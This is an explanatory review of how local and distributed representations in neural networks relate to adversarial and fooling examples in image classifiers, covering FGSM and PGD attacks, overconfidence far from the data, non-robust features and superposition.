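# Local versus distributed representations in neural networks and their effect on adversarial robustness

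## Local codes, distributed codes and inputs that fool networks

An artificial neural network represents an object, a word or a class of image by the activity of many simple elements called units. In a local code, a single unit stands for a single thing and responds to little else. In a distributed code, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ordinary training mostly produces distributed codes, and networks trained this way have two well-known faults. An alteration too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph, and many networks confidently label images of nothing at all, such as random noise. Several research groups have built networks with more local codes, hoping they would be harder to fool. Whether they are harder to fool involves several separate questions, because "local" has at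 least three meanings and resisting altered photographs is a different task from staying unsure about noise.

### Units, weights and scores

A unit takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight from a list $w$, and adds the products and a constant $b$, called the bias, to get $z = w^\top x + b$. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the image. One filter, with its responses averaged over positions, then counts as one unit.

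The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class. Its raw sums are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People usually read the largest probability as the network's confidence. Doubling the logits leaves their order unchanged but raises the top probability to 0.87, so confidence depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. Softmax also has no output for "none of these", and the closest it can give is an even split between the classes.

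Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Each step is based on the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with respect to each weight. Most attacks use the gradient with respect to the input, which is computed in the same way.

### Four objects in four units or in two

Suppose a network has to represent a cup, a key, a shoe and a lamp, using units that are either on (1) or off (0).

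| Object | Four one-object units (A, B, C, D) | Two shared units (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1000 | 00 |
| Key | 0100 | 01 |
| Shoe | 0010 | 10 |
| Lamp | 0001 | 11 |

The four-unit scheme is what *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation, with one computing element for each entity. The two-unit scheme is distributed, since P is on for both the shoe and the lamp and Q for both the key and the lamp. It needs half as many units, and the difference grows quickly with the number of objects. Twenty one-object units can represent twenty objects, whereas twenty shared units have $2^{20}$ patterns, a little over a million. *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* (Földiák, 2002) compares the local scheme to a computer keyboard, where each letter has its own key, and the distributed scheme to ASCII code, where each letter is a string of shared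 bits.

If the object is a key and one unit has the wrong value, the local code 0100 becomes either 0000, which represents nothing, or a pattern such as 0110, which represents a key and a shoe together. A later stage that accepts exactly one object can detect either error. In the two-unit code, 01 becomes 00 or 11, which are the valid codes for "cup" and "lamp", so the error can't be detected from the pattern alone.

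Permanent damage has similar effects. If unit B dies, the local network can no longer recognize the key but still recognizes the other three objects. If unit Q sticks at 0, the distributed network reads every key as a cup and every lamp as a shoe, so its "cup" and "shoe" answers are unreliable even when they are right. Sharing units also causes errors when two objects appear at once. A key (01) and a shoe (10) together switch on both units, which is the code for a lamp (11). The local code represents the same pair as 0110, which can't be mistaken for a single object because each object has its own unit.

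Part of what looks like a benefit of local codes comes from their spacing, since any two valid codes differ in at least two places. A distributed code can have the same spacing. Suppose we add a third shared unit, R, that is on whenever exactly one of P and Q is on. The codes become 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each unit is still on for two objects, but any single error now produces a pattern that stands for no object. This helps only if something checks for invalid patterns. An ordinary classifier already has a local code in its last layer, with one unit per class, but adversarial inputs still fool it because the program reading that layer just takes the largest score.

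Sparse codes lie between the extremes, with only a small share of the units active for any one input. With 100 units, a code that activates exactly two at a time has 4,950 patterns, compared with 100 for a local code. In Földiák's comparison, local codes allow very fast learning without interference between items, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another; dense codes generalise well but have strong interference; and sparse codes have most of the capacity of dense codes while keeping interference under control. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) adds that a local code may use a small set of units for an item, as long as no unit serves two items.

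A sparse code is not necessarily a local one. Sparseness describes how many units are active, not whether the inputs that activate a given unit have anything in common. In the rodent hippocampus, where activity is very sparse, the same neuron can respond to quite different places in two similar environments. Forcing a network's activity to be sparse therefore does not by itself give each unit a single meaning.

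### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists debated these codes for decades before research on fooling image classifiers began, and much of the debate applies to that research. The first argument for distributed codes is that they help networks generalise. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, changing the connections from the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network links gorillas with liking onions too, but more weakly. With one unit per animal, the new fact affects only the chimpanzee unit unless the designer adds another mechanism to spread it. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that the same overlap causes interference when the facts are unrelated.

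They also argue that new concepts are easier to learn in a distributed code. A local code needs a spare unit with suitable connections, which may not exist. If a million units each connect at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one of them connects to a particular set of six is about one in a million. A distributed code needs only a new stable pattern over the existing units.

Their evidence on damage comes from a small simulation. The network had 30 input units for letters, 20 shared intermediate units and 30 output units for elements of meaning, and it learned 20 words with arbitrary meanings to 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words without wiping out any, which is the graceful degradation that distributed codes are known for. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and 83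 of those failures produced exactly the meaning of another word, the same kind of mistake as in the two-unit code for keys and lamps. This result is quoted less often than the graceful degradation, but it matters more for adversarial errors.

Localists reply that a model can use both kinds of representation. *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000) defines a localist model as one that has local representations, whether or not it also has distributed ones. The standard illustration is McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, which has separate layers of units for letter strokes, letters and whole words. It has one unit for the word "time", so it is localist about words. In the letter layer, however, "time" is a pattern over four units, each of which is also used for other words. Page's opponents want every layer to use distributed codes, with no units for whole words.

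Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, classifies a model as localist about words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. That unit may also respond, more weakly, to similar words, and several units may represent the same word. This redundancy answers the objection that localist models are vulnerable to damage, because the word survives the loss of one copy. Földiák calculates that if two copies each work 99% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99.99% of the time. Redundancy does not protect against an attacker who alters the input, because identical copies receive the same altered input and make the same error. A model's tolerance of damaged units is therefore poor evidence that it will withstand adversarial inputs.

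In 2009, Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, applied the case for local codes to the brain. He argued that the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that codes for one familiar person, object or word, deserved serious consideration. Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, with two objections that any designer of a local network will face.

A code is local only relative to a stated set of entities. The letter layer of the reading model, for example, is local for letters but distributed for words. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, instead calls a unit localist whenever its activity has a meaning on its own, even if it also helps represent something larger. By that standard, all three layers of the reading model are local. This definition is useful for inspecting a network unit by unit, but it doesn't specify who decides what a unit means.

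The other objection concerns what should count as one thing. Plaut and McClelland give the examples of a tulip in a vase on McClelland's table and a piece of toast that Bowers may once have eaten for breakfast. Nobody has a neuron for a slice of toast seen once. If the unit stands for toast in general, it treats many slices as identical even though they differ in ways that sometimes matter. If every slice gets its own unit and recognition pools them all, knowledge of toast is spread over many units and the theory is no longer localist. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that the theory was only meant to cover familiar categories. A particular tulip needs its own unit only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit crosses its threshold, and activity at lower levels represents the detail.

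Bowers's answer means that the theory does not need a neuron for every slice of toast. Other units represent the detail, and their code may well be distributed. A network designer faces the same situation. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so it is easy to say what the code in the last layer is local relative to, but no such list is given for the earlier layers, where an attack takes effect.

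Recordings from neurons are harder to interpret than either side first suggested. An influential study of 14 face-responsive cells in monkeys concluded that the code was distributed, because the number of faces an observer could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of cells recorded. Page (2017) reproduced this pattern in a simulated network built with local codes. A unit for one face responds partially to similar faces, and those partial responses carry information. Conversely, Plaut and McClelland point out that a cell that responded to one face out of 27 might have responded to others that weren't tested. Both problems also arise when researchers label a network's units by the inputs that activate them.

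Researchers also disagree about whether to build local codes into a network or let training find them. Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, prefer to let training find them. They report that training tends to produce dense, overlapping codes where similar inputs need similar outputs, and much sparser codes where similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in matching faces to names. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, cite earlier findings that local codes sometimes emerge on their own in both artificial and biological networks. Since the task as well as the architecture can give rise to a local code, a comparison between a "local" and a "distributed" network has to hold the task fixed.

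### Three things people call "local"

Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, argued that the two terms were open to misinterpretation and made a poor taxonomy. The problem is worse in work on robustness, because "local" has two other meanings there besides one unit per concept.

A unit's response, or a class score, is local in input space if it is high only inside a bounded region around some pattern. The region is a set of similar whole inputs, not a part of the picture. The standard example is the radial basis function (RBF) unit, whose output falls as the input moves away from a stored centre. In contrast, an ordinary unit's weighted sum keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weight vector.

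Local connectivity means that a unit receives input from only part of the image or other input, called its receptive field, such as a small square of pixels. This limits where the unit gets its information but not which patterns within that field activate it.

A unit can stand for a single concept, take input from only a small part of the image, or respond only within a bounded region of input space, and a network can have any one of these properties without the others. The class unit at the end of an ordinary classifier stands for one concept, but it depends on the whole image and its score is not confined to a bounded region. A filter covering three by three pixels has local connections, but it may help to represent every object in the data set, and its response can grow without limit as contrast rises. An RBF unit that takes the whole image as input responds only near its centre, but it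 depends on every pixel.

Hinton and colleagues supply the most instructive mixed case, which they call coarse coding. Imagine marking the position of a dot on a sheet with $n$ units, each of which fires when the dot falls inside its own circular zone. If the zones are small and do not overlap, one unit fires and the code is local. If they are large and overlap, many units fire, and only their combination pins down the dot. Each unit still responds only within a bounded region, but the code is now distributed. It is also more precise. In a space of $k$ dimensions, with zones of radius $r$, the accuracy $a$ of the overlapping scheme follows

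$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

whereas the accuracy of the one-unit-per-zone scheme grows only as the $k$th root of $n$. Doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies accuracy by 32. The gain has limits: the dots must be far apart, and neighbouring dots must call for similar responses. Still, a designer who wants units that fall silent far from familiar inputs does not have to pay for one unit per concept. Nor does giving every concept its own unit guarantee that any unit will fall silent. Overlap of a related kind appears inside trained networks as superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions.

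### Adversarial examples and fooling examples

An adversarial example is a slightly altered real input that a network misclassifies but a person would not. A fooling example belongs to no class, but the network still classifies it with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, measured both on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Slight alterations made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. They also gave a similar network random noise and counted an error whenever it assigned any class a probability above one half. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

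Training can make a network much harder to fool but leave it overconfident when it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples as well as normal ones, and its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the altered digits it still misclassified was 81.4%. They also trained a network to make no errors on random noise, but a single deliberate adjustment to the noise could still fool it. Measured success on fooling examples therefore depends on whether testers searched for inputs that cause errors.

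"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The commonest is the max norm, under which no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty = \max_i |\tilde{x}_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. The effect of a given $\epsilon$ depends on the data. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, where pixels are nearly all black or white and a person can still read the altered digit. For a photograph they used 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The Euclidean norm, another common choice, limits the total size of the change, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. A robustness figure is therefore very hard to interpret without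 the norm and $\epsilon$ used to measure it.

A max-norm attacker may change every pixel slightly, while a patch attacker may change the pixels in a small region by any amount, as if sticking a printed label on the scene. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 covers about 2% of the area. People can easily see the patch but still recognise the object around it. A patch affects only the units whose receptive fields overlap it, so local connectivity can limit the damage, but a faint change spread over the whole image reaches every unit, however small its receptive field.

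### Attacks that follow the gradient

To find a harmful change within the budget, an attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the correct answer less likely. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

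Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct class. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. If the loss is linear in the input, this step increases it as much as the max-norm limit allows. For logistic regression, a classifier with a single weighted sum, the step also finds the worst possible change exactly. In a deep network, the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, so one long step can overshoot.

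Iterated FGSM takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Starting from $x^{0} = x$, it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The operation $\Pi$ brings the result back within the budget. For the max norm, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, then to the valid brightness range. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, a pixel that began at 0.50 can end anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53, however many steps the attack takes.

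Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, usually with more steps, but starts from a random point inside the budget:

$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

The attacker runs PGD from several random starts and succeeds if any run ends in a misclassification. The random starts matter because the loss can be nearly flat at $x$ and steep a short distance away. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, can therefore be much lower under PGD than under FGSM for the same network and budget. Even when robust accuracy under PGD is high, there may be adversarial examples that the attack missed because the gradient misled it. This is known as gradient masking.

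## Diagnosing the fault: units that add up small changes and grow confident far from the data

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to a basic operation of units, adding up their inputs. This explanation, the linearity hypothesis, is one of several reasons to expect units that respond more locally to improve robustness. The reasons differ in strength and don't all concern the same failure.

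### Many small changes, one large sum

If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the input $x$, a unit's weighted sum changes by $w^\top \eta$. Under a max-norm budget, the most damaging choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lower every input with a negative one by the same amount. The sum then moves by

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

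where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the mean absolute weight. Take a unit that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with a mean absolute weight of 0.05. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, its sum can move by $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 3.92$. In a two-class logistic classifier, that turns a score of −2 into 1.92, and a probability of 0.12 into 0.87.

Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because most of it cancels. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical change in the sum is $0.1 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$. Training on noise is therefore a poor substitute for training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with the full budget randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

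Deep networks are often built from ReLUs and similar units, which are linear over wide ranges because that makes them easy to train. Near a given input, the whole network should therefore behave roughly like a single linear unit. The success of FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, supports this, as does the way errors carry over between models. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a classifier with no hidden layers and to an RBF network. When the deep network and the classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network.

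Local connectivity shrinks the sum in any one unit. With the same weights and budget, a unit that reads nine pixels moves by only 0.045. But the next layer adds up many such units, so small receptive fields only delay the summation unless something discards small changes along the way. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) describes a digit classifier that learned to discard them when its developers trained it on PGD examples. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, 29 were close to zero and the other three each had a single non-zero weight. The layer only scaled and thresholded pixels, which could keep changes within the budget in the flat part of the ReLU. This did not protect the classifier when the same constant was added to every pixel, which is much like changing the background shade. Galloway and colleagues judged this weakness worse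 than that of an undefended or well-regularised model.

### How far the sum has to move

A shift of 3.92 changes the answer only if the original score was within 3.92 of the boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linearity hypothesis ignores the size of the original score. The perturbation's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does $w^\top x$, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. They enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. The perturbations needed to fool the two classifiers looked equally strong, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

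For a linear classifier, the smallest per-pixel change that reaches the boundary is exactly

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Tanay and Griffin constructed a case where the numerator is large enough to protect the classifier. In their 100 by 100 pixel images, the left half is always noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. Changing each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.1 moves the sum by 500, but the boundary is 2,500 away, so the attacker needs a change of 0.5 per pixel. That change turns the right half mid-grey, so a person couldn't name the class either. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

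Their own explanation is that the boundary can tilt until it runs close to the data. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while $x_2$ is always 0. The scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 20x_2$ classify this data equally well. Fooling the first requires changing $x_1$ by just over 1, but changing both inputs by just over 1/21, or about 0.048, is enough to fool the second. The data gives a classifier no reason to avoid the weight of 20, but regularisation penalises large weights, and in their experiments more of it made linear classifiers harder to fool.

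Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Networks built from minimum operations, discussed with the fuzzy-logic designs, are further evidence against the linearity hypothesis. Summation is still how a small change becomes a large one in a linear unit. But $\epsilon m n$ alone can't show whether a classifier is vulnerable, so someone judging a design should compute $\epsilon^*$ or estimate it by attack.

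### Confidence that grows along a ray

Fooling examples have a different explanation. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class if its input moves far enough in almost any direction.

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region the same units are on, so the logits are linear: $f(x) = Vx + a$. Now follow a ray outward from the origin through the points $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ increasing. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in the same one for good. From there on, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$th row of $V$. The class with the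 steepest slope pulls away from all the others, and its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)^\top x + a_l - a_k}} \longrightarrow 1$$

The proof requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. The phrase "almost any direction" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

If two classes have logits $2t$ and $t$ along the ray, the first has probability $1/(1 + e^{-t})$, which is 0.73 at $t = 1$ and 0.99995 at $t = 10$. The input at $t = 10$ is further along the ray but need not resemble the class any better. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not stop the probability from approaching 1 as $t$ grows. If the constant is 10, the probability reaches 0.99995 at $t = 100$.

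Pixel values are limited to the range 0 to 1, so no ray through image space is infinite and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how far out the problem begins. They multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they moved the pixels back into the valid range, 98.7% of the noise images for MNIST and 99.9% of those for CIFAR-10 still received more than 95% confidence. They also proved that RBF networks approach equal confidence in every class far from the data.

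### Why one cure need not serve both failures

The summation argument concerns inputs within $\epsilon$ of a real image, whereas the ray argument concerns inputs far from all real images. A network could correctly classify every input within $\epsilon$ of a real digit and still become certain along every ray. Another network could assign equal probability to every class far from the data and still have a decision boundary very close to a real digit.

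Experiments support the first half of this claim. Galloway and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of networks trained on PGD examples towards each class in turn. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks reached 100% confidence in every class for images that were mostly unrecognisable, though a few digits were faintly visible.

Hein and colleagues trained some networks to give every class equal probability on noise. They trained others to do the same after an attack had changed the noise by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average top probability on CIFAR-10, where equal probabilities would be 0.10 each.

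| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted by an attack | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Training on worst-case noise nearly eliminated confident predictions on noise. It also lowered confidence on adversarial photographs, even though none were used in training. However, on CIFAR-10, confidence distinguished adversarial photographs from genuine ones barely better than chance. It did considerably better on house numbers.

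Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the two failures nevertheless share a geometric cause. For each class, they collected images to which a network gave more than 90% probability and estimated how many independent directions those images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the confident region for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the number of directions fell.

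The two failures are only loosely linked, so one can occur without the other. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had confident regions with dimensions between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its confident images looked like noise. Dimension also ignores a region's size. This matters for local designs because a tiny ball around one stored image would have the full 3,072 dimensions even though almost no inputs fall inside it. For units with bounded responses, the distance from an ordinary input to the confident region is a better measure.

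### Decision regions joined by a path

A class's decision region is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it. The region is connected if a path joins any two of its points without leaving it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected under these conditions:

- No hidden layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it. Width here counts a filter separately at each position.
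- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, so no unit's weights are a combination of the others'.
- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and able to take any value. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, meets this condition.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, a class occupies an intersection of half-spaces, which is connected. Stepping back through a layer means undoing the activation function and then undoing a linear map onto the same number of dimensions or fewer, and both steps keep the region connected. In a layer wider than the one before, the possible activations form a sheet in a larger space, and a connected region can meet that sheet in several separate places. One extra unit can be enough to produce separate regions, as Nguyen and colleagues showed by training a network with two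 inputs and three hidden units.

A class with two dissimilar kinds of member may need a region connecting them, and that region may pass close to another class. To illustrate this, Nguyen and colleagues rotated one image of the digit 1. Rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the "tilted" class, and rotations within 5 degrees of upright formed the other. A network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units learned the training set perfectly. The researchers then found a path from a left-leaning digit to a right-leaning one along which the network confidently classified every sampled point as tilted, including images that looked upright.

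This is only a weak reason to expect adversarial examples in most current networks. The theorem guarantees a connecting path but doesn't determine how close it comes to real images, and the researchers found their path by first constructing an adversarial image and then routing the path through it. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks or any network with an early layer wider than its input. For example, sixteen filters applied at every position of a 32 by 32 colour image give 16,384 outputs from 3,072 inputs. Units that respond only near stored patterns could give each kind of class member its own separate region, but extra width also makes separate regions possible.

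### Predictive patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues locate the fault in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta$:

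$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile feature, which they call non-robust, meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the model from using such features.

Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would misclassify the test photographs. Accuracy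 was still 43.7%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

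The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute between them suggests. Suppose each of an image's 784 pixels is on average 0.02 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. One pixel predicts the class 54% of the time. The sum of all the pixels predicts it 99.7% of the time, so a good classifier should add them up. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.04 toward the other class reverses the pattern, and accuracy falls to 0.3%. Tanay and Griffin are right that adding pixels doesn't make the attack larger relative to the signal, because both grow in proportion. But more pixels still matter, because they make a signal of 0.02 per pixel reliable enough to be worth learning.

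Giving this brightness pattern its own unit in a local network would make the network's reliance on it easier to see, but an attacker could still reverse the pattern. The network has to stop relying on the pattern, and switching to a local representation does not by itself make it do so.

### Evidence that separates the accounts

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to count these. They attacked one network and tested the resulting examples on four others, trained identically from different random starts. If the other networks' answers also changed, the attack had probably altered a pattern that all of them had learned from the data. If their outputs barely changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network, which the paper calls a bug.

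On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network hardly affected the other four networks. At 8/255, the usual budget for this data set, only 0.2% had so little effect. Shared linear behaviour could also make attacks carry over, so this count alone doesn't show that the data are responsible. Crawford and colleagues found stronger evidence by repeating the relabelling experiment, which gave 62.0% and 33.4% in its two versions. When they used attacks chosen to have little effect on the other networks, the figures dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. These attacks, the bugs, therefore contain almost no usable information about the classes, unlike the attacks that carry over.

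The two kinds also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. But it left the average change needed to manipulate the shared patterns at 0.013 per pixel, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A local design that only reduces network-specific bugs could therefore look robust at very small perturbation limits and fail at the usual one.

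Adversarial vulnerability may also come from superposition, in which a network stores features so that they overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that researchers still have no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples, and propose superposition as a major cause, perhaps the main one. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) find that interference between overlapping features is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

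Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account with the fragile-features account. Elimadi trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units, with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting, including settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The result fits both accounts, but the set-up made it likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, so the attacker could make changes several times larger than any weak feature's value.

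## Diagnosing the fault: many features sharing few units

A layer of 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents 100 features there, some directions have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. On ordinary inputs the traces do little harm, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly and make the traces add up. Superposition could cause adversarial examples in this way. This possibility is also one of the more direct arguments for local codes, since features with their own units can't overlap.

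### Reading one feature from a crowded layer

Let feature $i$ have activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1 with one entry per unit. The layer's activity is the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The simplest way to read feature $j$ is to project $h$ onto that feature's direction:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The first term is the value we want, and the sum is the interference. Each $v_j^\top v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is zero when they are at right angles.

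A distributed code can avoid interference too. If two features have the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by overlapping directions rather than by how many features a unit responds to. Avoiding interference is therefore a reason to have enough units for the features, but not a reason to prefer one unit per feature over any other arrangement at right angles.

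Networks accept some overlap because it lets them store more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When most features were active most of the time, the network stored only as many features as it had hidden units. When features were rarely active, it stored more features than hidden units by using overlapping directions.

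In the smallest case, two features share one hidden unit, with weights 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, $h$ is positive, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers it and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives zero for the second. If only the second is active, the reverse happens. The scheme fails only when both are active and cancel each other. If each is active 5% of the time, independently, both are active in one input in 400. Without the ReLU, the second readout would be wrong whenever the first feature was active. Elhage and colleagues show that superposition is never worthwhile in such a linear network.

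### Five features in two units

With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and two hidden units, the directions form a regular pentagon. Each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 0.31 and −0.81, so for directions of length 1 the readout of feature 1 is

$$r_1 = x_1 + 0.31\,(x_2 + x_5) - 0.81\,(x_3 + x_4)$$

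Suppose only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1. The readout for feature 1 should be 0 but is 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes this error for feature 1 and every other inactive feature. The bias also lowers the readout for feature 2 from 1 to 0.69, which trained networks offset by making the directions slightly longer. Two or more features are active together on only about 2.3% of inputs, so errors in those cases add little to the training loss.

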